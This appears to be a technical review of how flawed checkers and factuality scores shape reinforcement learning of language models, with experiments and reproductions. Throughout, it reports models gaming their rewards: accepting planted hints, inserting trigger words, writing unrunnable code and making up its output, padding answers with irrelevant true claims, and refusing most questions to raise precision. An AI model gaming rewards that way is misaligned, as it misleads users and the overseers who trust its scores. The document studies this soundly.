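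They tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to use a table to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, giving a twelve-digit answer, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which the last two digits were right and the rest was wrong, so copying the hint produced an error that the checker accepted. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers. They then did five runs of reinforcement learning with GRPO, each with 20 rounds.

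| | Correct | Accepted errors | Accepted in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 30.5% | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| GRPO alone | 2.2% | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| GRPO, auditing every accepted response | 97.2% | 1.7% | 98.9% |
| GRPO, auditing a quarter of them | 95.2% | 4.4% | 99.5% |

On acceptance alone, the three trained models are almost indistinguishable. One of them is nearly always wrong.

The researchers planted the shortcut and taught the model to use it, so the experiment doesn't show how often such a collapse happens in practice. It does show that a few labels can make a large difference, since auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took only 72 audits per run on average. A simpler correction that skipped the removal step worked more slowly but ended up just as accurate, with 98.4% correct under full auditing and 96.1% under quarter auditing. The benefit therefore came mainly from knowing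 which responses were wrong.

A program could compute the right answer for this task, so audits took no expert time. Auditing open-ended work could take experts much longer. At the pace of those who graded the Olympiad proofs in Hard2Verify, 72 audits would take about 180 hours. Audits of prose would also contain mistakes, which the theorem doesn't allow for.

### The case that noisy rewards do little harm

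Other researchers have found that training still works well with a faulty checker. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B on short Python exercises. Each time a prompt came up, they deliberately flipped all the test verdicts on its group of responses with a fixed probability. When this probability was 20% or less, the model's average score late in training stayed within one percentage point of the score with clean rewards. At 30% it was about two points lower, and from 40% it dropped substantially. There were few runs, so the uncertainty is larger than these small differences. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

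Flipping every verdict in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. In the earlier example of eight responses to 17 × 24, the advantage of an accepted response would change from +1.73 to −1.73. If all the verdicts in a group flip together with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-p)A - pA = (1-2p)A$, where $A$ is the advantage without flips. At 20%, this is 0.6 times $A$, or +1.04, which is smaller but still has the correct sign.

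A similar calculation covers any checker whose errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether the response is correct and not on anything else about it. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, set it out. On average, a correct response earns 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong one earns the false-positive rate. The difference between them, known as Youden's index, is

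$$1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}$$

A checker that makes both kinds of error 20% of the time has an index of 0.6, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates. While the index is positive, correct answers receive more reward on average than incorrect ones, and random errors mostly slow learning. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it learns to give wrong answers.

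Gupta and Joshi report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards on 40% of training questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped in the same experiments, and other work found that random errors greatly reduced performance when training had a fixed length and a penalty for drifting from the original model.

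None of this contradicts Moya and colleagues, because they study a different kind of error. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a prompt came up, and they note that their experiment does not model persistent blind spots. When errors are random, no wrong response is reliably accepted. But a checker with a blind spot accepts the same wrong response every time, so that response gets the same reward as a correct one, however low the checker's overall error rate.

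In an experiment that comes closer to this, Plesner and colleagues also replaced the software that runs the tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, not far below the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked early at 0.704 and then declined, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the code they should have accepted, but the smaller one also accepted more errors. This is weak evidence about the cause because there was only one run per judge.

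### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted systematic errors in the checker, meaning errors that depend on what the response contains. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an exact checker, training raised the models from about 20% correct to about 90%.

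Rejecting correct answers did surprisingly little lasting damage. One checker rejected every answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all of them. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, while the other model, OLMo, learned to insert repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Systematic rejection blocks learning if the model can't avoid it, as when a checker rejects every answer in a subject area.

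Accepting wrong answers was more dangerous, and the damage depended on which wrong answers the checker accepted. One checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", and another any response containing "python". Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the exact checker. Models trained with the "Certainly" checker put the word at the start of an ordinary worked solution, which left the arithmetic intact. With "python", the models wrote code they couldn't run and then made up its output.

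Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a pattern's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage an exact checker would have given the responses that contain the pattern. Patterns that were common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. Common patterns with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau, in which the model improved for a while and then stalled because nearly every response passed. Rare patterns with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before the model learned to exploit them.

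Another of their experiments shows the risk of choosing a checker by its error rate. One checker accepted any answer close enough to the true value, on either side. Another accepted near misses on only one side, so it made strictly fewer errors at the start. But it trained worse models, probably because it taught them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Occasional access to an exact checker helped, but less than the success of Moya and colleagues' audits might suggest. Using it on every tenth step mostly rescued the runs that had stalled. Preventing a collapse required an exact check on every second step, and in most cases the models still produced the trigger alongside correct reasoning. Moya and colleagues' correction pushes directly against known errors, whereas alternating checkers only occasionally withholds the reward for them. The tasks and models differ too much to tell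 how far this explains the difference in results.

### Errors in checkers that people actually use

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied how a test suite's existing errors, rather than planted ones, affect training. Zhang publicly committed to the main analysis in advance. MBPP, a widely used set of basic Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them every time. Zhang trained one group of models with these tests as the reward and another with a separate set of about 105 tests per problem, keeping everything else the same.

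The weaker tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but made almost no difference to the models' ability. On new problems, the models trained with the larger set of tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with an estimated upper limit of 0.75. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs from the main model that had earned a reward but failed the larger set, and found that about 48% were wrong. Most of the others had failed because of flaws in the extra tests and similar problems.

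Unlike the "{" in mathematics, these errors didn't spread during training. They made up about the same share of rewarded programs at the end as at the start, and the untrained models already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs. One likely reason is that the errors had nothing in common for the model to learn, since a bug that the tests miss on one problem doesn't help on the next. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and were mostly trained for 400 steps. Runs of 800 steps on two of the three models showed no growth either, although a moderate rise could have been missed in one of them.

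In this study, a check that needed little compute predicted before training which problems would produce errors. Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. Problems ranked in nearly the same order by this measure as by wrongly rewarded programs during training, with a correlation of 0.80. The check works for mistakes a model already makes, but it is much less likely to reveal a trick the model hasn't yet learned.

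Huang and colleagues' comparison shows why it also matters whether a checker accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones. When their hand-written rules accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time, but the rules rejected about 14% of correct answers, often because the format was unfamiliar. These rejections lowered performance somewhat, as the 2.3-point gain with the off-the-shelf model shows, but they did not create wrong answers for the policy to exploit. A language model accepts many of the correct answers that the rules reject, but it may introduce errors that the policy can trigger.

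Some models are riskier to use as checkers than others. Huang and colleagues also trained a policy against xVerify, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first. The reward from xVerify stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. The off-the-shelf model also showed no visible exploitation during training, but in a separate test it accepted empty symbols such as "{" as answers 23.6% of the time. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find this flaw. If so, a checker that shows no visible exploitation in one training run may still fail when used to train a stronger model.

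A checker for prose can make both kinds of error. If it relies on a source that calls Volker Strassen "Wolfgang", it rewards one false claim about one man, which is like a hole in the tests for one programming problem. Padding an answer with safe claims, or writing in a style that a model judge favors, can raise the score on any topic, so these habits are more like "python" or "{". A few hundred random audits would probably expose such a habit, because it would appear in many responses, but they would almost certainly miss the error in Strassen's name.

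## Checking a long answer claim by claim

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, and even a single sentence can contain both. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) split biographies written by ChatGPT into short statements, about 4.4 per sentence. In 40% of the sentences, Wikipedia supported some statements but not others, so they checked each statement separately and reported the share that had support. According to *TriQua* (2026), automatic checkers for long answers generally still work this way.

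### From an answer to a list of verdicts

Checking a long answer claim by claim takes five steps. A language model extracts the claims from the answer and rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own. A search retrieves evidence for each claim, a language model labels the claim as supported or not, and a formula turns the labels into a score.

Min and colleagues built FActScore for biographies. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, extended the method to other topics. *HalluLens* (2025) describes SAFE as a combination of GPT-3.5 and Google Search. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) introduced VeriScore a few months after SAFE. They criticized both earlier systems for assuming that every statement can be checked.

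| Step | FActScore (May 2023) | SAFE (March 2024) | VeriScore (June 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract claims | Everything in the text | Everything, minus claims it judges irrelevant | Only claims that evidence could settle |
| Make them self-contained | No | In a separate rewriting step | During extraction, using nearby sentences |
| Retrieve evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search | Google Search, up to ten results |
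| Label | Supported or not | Supported or not | Supported or not, with unclear cases as "not" |
| Aggregate | Share supported | F1@K | F1@K |

A claim must be self-contained to work as a search query. FActScore extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, but the claim doesn't include his name. Missing context can also reverse a verdict. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of a claim about John Smith's views on government regulation, taken from a sentence about one particular area. A search might find Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare, and the checker would then reject a claim that was correct in its original context.

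Song and colleagues found that SAFE's lists of claims included anecdotes such as "My grandpa assembled a TV." SAFE also split one statement about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, the first of which was that Longwood House is a place. Three annotators preferred VeriScore's lists to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgments. But they were told to pick the list with the most verifiable content, which is what VeriScore aims for, and the comparison left out the SAFE step that discards irrelevant claims.

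Checking an answer claim by claim takes a lot of computation. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that an average answer has 14 sentences and yields 23 claims, and that checking them with VeriScore takes about 60 calls to models and search engines and 100 seconds. VeriScore is still used, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) made it the main measure of factuality, running it with GPT-5.

### Scoring one short biography

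If a checker extracts T claims from an answer and finds S of them supported, the precision, the recall at K and their harmonic mean are

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

with F1@K set to zero when S is zero. K is the number of supported claims that counts as a complete answer. Without the recall term, a model could get a perfect score by making one safe claim.

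Take an invented biography: "Ilona Varga was a Hungarian botanist. She was born in Pécs in 1902 and studied in Vienna. She discovered four species of moss, wrote a textbook on mosses and taught at a girls' school for ten years." It contains eight claims: her nationality, profession, birthplace, birth year, studies, discoveries, textbook and teaching. Suppose the search supports six, but it finds a source that lists three species of moss instead of four, and it finds nothing about the school. With K = 10, precision is 6/8 = 0.75, recall is 6/10 = 0.6 and F1@10 is 0.67. The biography's first sentence alone would have a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.2, for an F1@10 of 0.33.

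Adding four true statements about the city of Pécs raises S to 10 and T to 12. Precision becomes 0.83, recall becomes 1 and F1@10 becomes 0.91, although the reader has learned nothing more about Varga.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found such padding in real answers while retesting five published training methods. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil type. More than 90% of the claims in this answer counted as supported. Among models that gave long answers, 36% to 46% of biographies contained at least one supported but irrelevant claim.

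When Amatya and colleagues used a language model to filter out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a broader set of factual requests. The true effect is probably smaller, because the filter removed too many claims. In a human audit, among claims on which both annotators agreed, the filter was correct for 99% of those it kept but only 55% of those it removed. Repetition and trivial statements also raise precision, and *Core* (2024) proposes counting only claims that are informative and unique.

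A score can depend more on the choice of K than on the quality of the answers. SAFE's developers based K on the answer lengths that people prefer. *HalluLens* reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K at 64 but 66.4 with K at 178. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims across the models being compared, so a model's score depends on which other models are tested. In Amatya and colleagues' data, the same biographies by an untrained Llama model scored 0.44 when K came from a group of twelve models and 0.33 when it came from a single model.

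Each claim also has the same weight. If Varga had really been a chemist, the biography's mistake would count as one wrong claim in eight, the same as a wrong birthplace. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) proposes scores that take each claim's importance into account.

### Where support and truth part

Suppose Varga did teach at the school for ten years, but the only record is in the school's paper archive. Suppose also that she was born in 1904, but an online encyclopedia wrongly gives 1902 and other sites have copied the error. The checker has then rejected a true claim and accepted a false one. The 75% precision score still equals the share of claims that are true, because the two mistakes cancel.

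Such cancelling can make a checker look better than it is. Min and colleagues compared average scores from several automatic checkers with those from human annotators. The best checker's average came within 1.4 points of the human average for InstructGPT's biographies and 0.4 for ChatGPT's. But labeling claims at random would have come within 7.5 and 8.3 points. When used as a checker, ChatGPT judged individual claims better than the checker with the most accurate averages, but its own averages were further off because most of its mistakes were accepting claims it should have rejected. Individual verdicts matter more for training because they determine which responses are rewarded.

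Missing evidence is far more common than contrary evidence. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and were inconclusive for the other 42%. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported". Search results conflicted with only 16 of the 144 claims in this combined group, and for 7 of those, other results supported the disputed part. A reader who takes "unsupported" to mean "false" will therefore be wrong about many of these claims.

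Claims about how facts connect are especially likely to end up in this group. One example was the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as a martial artist. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation without finding any evidence on whether the victory solidified the reputation. VeriScore also uses only the titles and short excerpts shown in search results, which seldom contain that kind of reasoning.

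The share of claims counted as unsupported depends on the source used to check them. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biography claims twice, first with a web search and then with the person's Wikipedia article. Precision was about twenty points lower with Wikipedia for every model that gave long answers. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported, and two models that had scored below the untrained model in the web check scored above it in the Wikipedia check.

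*FactAlign* (2024), by contrast, reports that replacing Google with a Wikipedia search in SAFE made very little difference. Differences between the two tests could explain the conflicting results. *FactAlign* used general topics and was not limited to one article per answer. It also measured the correlation between the counts from the two searches (0.93 for supported claims), which can stay high even if one source consistently supports fewer claims.

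A wider search has its own risk, because websites repeat each other's mistakes. In February 2012 a group of British students edited Wikipedia to say that Alan MacMasters had invented the electric toaster in 1893. Several newspapers and organizations repeated the story before the hoax came to light in July 2022. Before then, a checker could have found the claim on Wikipedia and elsewhere, but the second source would have added no evidence if it had copied the first.

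Claims can be checked more strictly when they are mostly arithmetic and an authoritative record exists. *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026) describes VeriFin, which compares financial claims with filed data and tests them with a logic solver. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. Few claims in a typical biography or essay are mostly arithmetic and covered by an authoritative record.

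### How far to trust the verdicts

To test how accurately VeriScore uses the evidence it retrieves, two members of Amatya's team independently labeled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. Both thought that 24 were not claims. They agreed on 78% of the claims that both labeled for support. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

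The annotators judged whether the search results supported each claim, not whether it was true, so accepting Varga's wrong birth year would have counted as a correct verdict. Excluding the claims on which the annotators disagreed probably also removed some of the hardest cases. Even so, the audit suggests that VeriScore rarely accepts unsupported claims but often rejects supported ones. It matched the annotators' shared verdict on 84% of claims, which implies that it rejected about a fifth of the claims they both found supported. That fraction would differ in a sample with a different mix of accepted and rejected claims.

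The list of claims can change from one run to the next. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses and got identical lists for fewer than half of them. Extraction looks much more reliable in other tests. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), only 1 of 410 extracted claims misstated the original answer, and 13 needed more context. *VetScore* (2026) found problems in 11 of 120 passages from veterinary answers, and correcting them barely changed the scores. These results are compatible because there are several faithful ways to divide a sentence into claims. For example, "Varga was a Hungarian botanist" can be one claim or two, and the choice changes both S and T.

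Checker errors matter more as models improve. In 2023, human annotators found support for 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies. OpenAI has since reported an error rate of about 1% for gpt-5-thinking with web browsing on the FActScore prompts. If 1% of a model's claims are false and a checker wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones, the checker will raise about five false alarms for every real error.

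Small error rates also compound if a developer wants a single verdict on the whole answer. Suppose an answer contains 30 claims, all true, and passes only if the checker accepts every one. If the checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently of one another, the answer passes with probability 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. If it rejects 20% of them, as in the audit, the probability falls to about 0.1%.

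Scoring by precision instead of pass or fail avoids this problem, but one false claim then barely changes the score. Suppose the same checker rejects 95% of false claims and 5% of true ones. On average, it accepts 28.5 of the 30 claims in the fully true answer, and 27.6 if one claim is false. This difference of 0.9 claims is smaller than the typical chance variation of about 1.2 claims.

In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. If the web has little about a person, many claims in that person's biography will fail together. For a given error rate, this clustering means more answers will be entirely true, but the ones that fail will tend to be about the same obscure subjects, so sampling more answers won't average out the errors.

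### True claims that mislead

A checker could label every claim correctly and still approve a misleading answer. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) uses "misleading" for content that is factually correct but implies something false or unsupported. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) gives the example of someone who has never played chess saying "I have never lost a game of chess".

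Omission can have a similar effect. Min and colleagues give the example of a high-precision biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession, but not how she regained it and became queen. F1@K penalizes answers with too few supported claims, but a claim about Mary's favorite food would raise recall as much as the missing explanation.

True claims can also combine into a false story. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, gave five language models search results about people who share a name, and four of the models tended to merge them into one person. A biography of "Dick Hanley" gave a swimmer's birth year, 1936, and a football coach's year of death, 1970. Because Wikipedia supports each date for one of the two men, the biography gets a FActScore of 100%. Their version, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would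 take to be about one person and checks them against a single person's article. Two models scored 8 to 16 points lower on D-FActScore than on FActScore.

A change in the order of events is harder to catch. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test built from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. The researchers had a language model divide each summary into events, shuffled the events, and had the model write a smooth story in the new order. In one example, Mike is violent toward Amy, who then leaves him and later goes out with John. The reordered version puts the outing first, which makes it seem to have provoked the violence.

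Zheng and colleagues measured how often a checker scores a true summary above a reordered one, where guessing would get 50%. FActScore, which splits the text into claims, got 50.45% using GPT-4o mini. The same model got 64.23% when it judged the whole text at once, so splitting the text seems to have removed information that the model could partly use. DoveScore, a new checker that also compares the order of events with the source, got 65.25%. "The violence came first" is itself a factual claim, and these extractors don't list it. Newer models may well do better on whole texts, but they can't recover the order from a list of claims that leaves it out. *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* found no criterion in the work it reviewed that guarantees that splitting a claim into parts preserves its truth.

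Misleading people with true statements, known as paltering, can do more harm than making things up. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) estimated how much several misleading techniques harmed people who made decisions after talking to an AI assistant in a marketplace experiment. Paltering lowered their utility, a measure of how good the decisions were for them, by 0.49 before the assistant was trained on human feedback and by 0.89 afterward, when the drop was larger than the one from unverified claims.

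True statements can also mislead the checker. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave six models a true statement that didn't apply to the question. The statement led them to a particular wrong answer on 29% of the questions they had answered correctly without it. One model was unusually easy to mislead, but the other five still averaged 21%. A model that labels claims could make the same mistake when a search returns accurate evidence about a different period or place.

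Tests of the models that write the answers rarely cover omission or true but misleading statements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, surveyed 50 benchmarks related to deception. All of them tested for made-up content, nine tested for omission, and three touched on true but misleading statements. Omission is hard to test because somebody has to specify what the answer should have included. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) avoids this problem by starting from a news article. A language model compares all the facts in the article with the subset that remains after a discussion among AI models, and judges whether the subset alone would seriously mislead a reader. Losing caveats and counterevidence can make the subset misleading even when it keeps many of the facts. Most open-ended answers have no such article to compare them with.

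## Training on claim-by-claim factuality scores

Developers can train a model on a factuality score by scoring several answers to the same prompt and making the higher-scoring ones more likely. Flaws in the score do more damage in training than in evaluation. For example, a score that overrates padded biographies would make evaluation results misleading, but using it in training would teach the model to pad.

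### Ranking answers before training

The first methods kept the slow checker out of the training loop. According to Amatya and colleagues, FactTune scored a model's answers with FActScore and paired better ones with worse ones. It then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. Developers call this offline training because they collect and score the answers before training begins.

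FLAME (2024) also changed the supervised stage before DPO, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. For prompts that ask for facts, it used the model's own answers instead of human-written ones, because training on facts a model doesn't know tends to make it hallucinate more. FLAME's reported FActScore on biographies was 47.9, compared with 42.3 for ordinary training. The supervised stage produced this gain, while DPO lowered the score in both versions, though by less in FLAME's.

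FactAlign, from the same year, labeled answers as desirable or undesirable instead of pairing them. An answer was desirable if its F1@100 was above the model's own average. FactAlign also labeled individual sentences and drew new answers from the partly trained model between rounds.

Offline methods such as DPO can easily teach a model to write less, because more precise answers leave out false claims and are therefore often shorter. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to prevent this by pairing only answers whose lengths differed by at most 10%. DPO then raised Llama-3.1-8B's precision from 45.0% to 67.8%, averaged over six benchmarks, and slightly increased the number of supported claims. But GPT-4o rated the trained model's answers better than the original model's in only 37.8% of comparisons.

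### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

The main method in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* scores new answers throughout training, as in training for mathematics. The model writes its reasoning before its answer, and the checker scores only the answer. Running VeriScore's steps in parallel cut the time to check an answer from about two minutes to less than five seconds. Amatya and colleagues call the method FactGRPO.

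An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. Any other answer with T claims, S of them supported, gets

$$r = \frac{S}{1+T} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu w$$

The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. In the third, w is 1 if a model judge rates the answer above one written by the original model, and 0 otherwise. The main published model was trained with λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so it had no separate reward for detail.

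Even without the detail term, this formula discourages very short answers. An answer whose only claim is true has perfect precision but scores 1/2 on the first term, while an answer with ten claims, all true, scores 10/11. The judge is meant to discourage irrelevant answers. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

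The first term rewards this kind of padding. An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 receives a reward of 8/11, or 0.73. One with 24 out of 30 has the same precision but receives 24/31, or 0.77. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims to the first answer raises its reward to 18/21, or 0.86, and leaves both false claims in place. Deleting the false claims instead would raise it to 8/9, or 0.89, the same reward as adding sixteen true but irrelevant claims.

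Adding a claim raises the first term on average when the claim's chance of being counted as supported is higher than the term's current value, which is 73% for the first answer. A fact about immigration law with a 95% chance would therefore raise the term on average, while a fact about Wildes himself with a 60% chance would lower it.

The judge's preference adds at most 0.1 to an answer's score. Ten irrelevant claims add 0.13 to the shorter answer's score, so padding it raises the score even if the answer loses the judge's preference. The same padding adds only 0.055 to the longer answer's score, which is less than that answer would lose if the judge stopped preferring it.

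Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with several versions of the reward. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
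| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model rewarded for precision and detail has the highest precision but the lowest win rate. Its answers contained more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. Adding the relevance term to the precision term raised the win rate by 11 points and lowered precision by less than two points. This suggests that a small weight on relevance can matter in practice, even though padding can sometimes outweigh it in the formula.

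These gains are large, but both training and evaluation relied on VeriScore, and no human checked the answers. The evaluation used the original version of VeriScore with different language models inside it, which guards against quirks of one model but not against flaws in the method.

Results on the hardest tier of the Factory benchmark are particularly difficult to interpret. Precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose from 7.8 to 20.2. The model had no search tool, so it must have either stated facts it had previously left out or switched to easier ones. GPT-4o preferred its answers on this benchmark only 47.1% of the time, which makes it doubtful that the additional claims were mostly useful.

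### Paying only when no contradiction turns up

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) replaced the graded score with a binary retrieval-augmented reward (binary RAR). Before training, they collected up to ten web pages for each prompt. During training, software selects the eight passages most relevant to an answer, and the language model Qwen3-32B compares them with the whole answer. The reward is 0 if Qwen3-32B finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. Because the system skips claim extraction, it checks answers two to four times as fast as VeriScore.

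Under this reward, an answer earns 0 if the verifier catches a false claim, no matter how many true claims the answer also contains. But each additional claim gives the verifier another chance to find a contradiction, and an answer with no claims always passes.

The reward itself does not prevent empty answers. Chen, Asai and colleagues relied on a penalty for drifting from the original model, and stopped training if the score on any of ten benchmarks of general ability fell by more than 10%. When they set the penalty too low, the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers, but tripling the penalty prevented this.

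Researchers trained two models and measured the share of unsupported claims in long answers. They also checked for side effects using AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges the overall quality of answers.

| Model and reward | Unsupported claims | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, binary RAR | 37.5% | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 66.2% | 41.7 |
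| Qwen3-4B, VeriScore | 46.9% | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, binary RAR | 37.7% | 43.0 |

Training with binary RAR reduced the average biography from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of supported claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Unsupported claims fell from about 21 to 5. Using a model judge of overall quality as the reward, instead of a factuality check, raised the 8B model's share of unsupported claims to 65.4%.

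The evaluation was stricter than the reward because it counted claims that the retrieved pages don't mention as unsupported, while the reward didn't penalize them. Song and colleagues found that such claims are far more common than contradicted ones. In the invented biography of Ilona Varga, a made-up teaching job probably wouldn't reduce the reward. Training may have reduced these claims anyway because the model can't predict which of its doubtful claims the pages will cover, so it learns to leave out doubtful claims in general.

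Two differences from FactGRPO make the comparison with VeriScore less conclusive. The VeriScore reward in this experiment appears to have been only the share of supported claims, without FactGRPO's relevance term, and FactGRPO's tests had already shown that answers get worse without that term. Chen, Asai and colleagues also trained with standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If four answers score 0.72, 0.73, 0.74 and 0.75, their advantages run from −1.34 to +1.34, even though the differences may be noise from the checker. FactGRPO used a variant without this division, so the same scores would give advantages from −0.015 to +0.015.

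Binary rewards avoid amplifying small differences, but on obscure subjects every sampled answer may fail, which leaves the model nothing to learn from.

Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried rewards between the two extremes. When they rewarded the share of claims without a contradiction, the model wrote correct but less relevant statements. When Qwen3-32B rated answers from 0 to 10 for factuality, the model exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles. Both judging the whole answer and giving no partial credit seem to have contributed to the result.

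### Five methods rebuilt

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five factuality methods: FLAME, FactAlign, FactGRPO, KnowRL and FAITH. The last two were designed mainly for short questions. KnowRL rewards correct answers and checks facts in the model's reasoning. FAITH samples several answers to estimate whether the model can answer correctly, and adds this estimate to the prompt.

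None of the five reproduced in full, even in its original setup, although some individual results did. FLAME, rebuilt with a 70-billion-parameter model, beat ordinary training by 2.6 points on biographies, compared with 5.6 in the original paper. But the published claim that this gain did not reduce helpfulness did not reproduce. A GPT-4 judge preferred FLAME's answers to those from ordinary training 37.7% of the time, compared with the published 51.2%.

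The clearest positive result comes from the released FactAlign model. It scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 than the model it started from, and made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones. Amatya and colleagues trained a smaller model with the method and it got worse, but they left out the general-purpose data used in the original training.

KnowRL's released model scored 5.7% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, up from 2.0% before training. This matched the published improvement, but the score counts only the questions a model attempts. The trained model declined 93% of the 500 questions, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

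Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the results in the same way. These are the results for biographies:

| Method | Claims per answer | Supported claims | Precision | F1@20, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 0.291 |
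| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 0.036 |

FAITH has the highest precision because its biographies average three words. With irrelevant claims removed, its precision is 37.2%, significantly higher than the untrained model's 28.3%. The gain has no practical value, since most answers contain nothing a reader could use.

FactGRPO, which scored 0.342, made the only other significant gain. The gain is small, and it is no longer significant when K is 23 instead of 20. On a broader set of factual requests, no method significantly improved precision or F1@K.

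FactGRPO and FAITH also lost about 18 and 25 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Both models had already lost this accuracy by the end of the supervised stage, so reinforcement learning did not cause the drop. More generally, the stage that used the factuality reward or preferences moved precision and F1@K by less than three points in either direction, and none of these changes was significant.

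### What the rewards paid for

Amatya and colleagues conclude that the five rewards encouraged a particular format or length more than factuality. They used each reward to score the answers from every method except FAITH, whose answers were very short. FLAME's reward ranked the untrained model's answers above FLAME's own. FactGRPO's answers scored highest on FactGRPO's reward only because all the others failed its format check.

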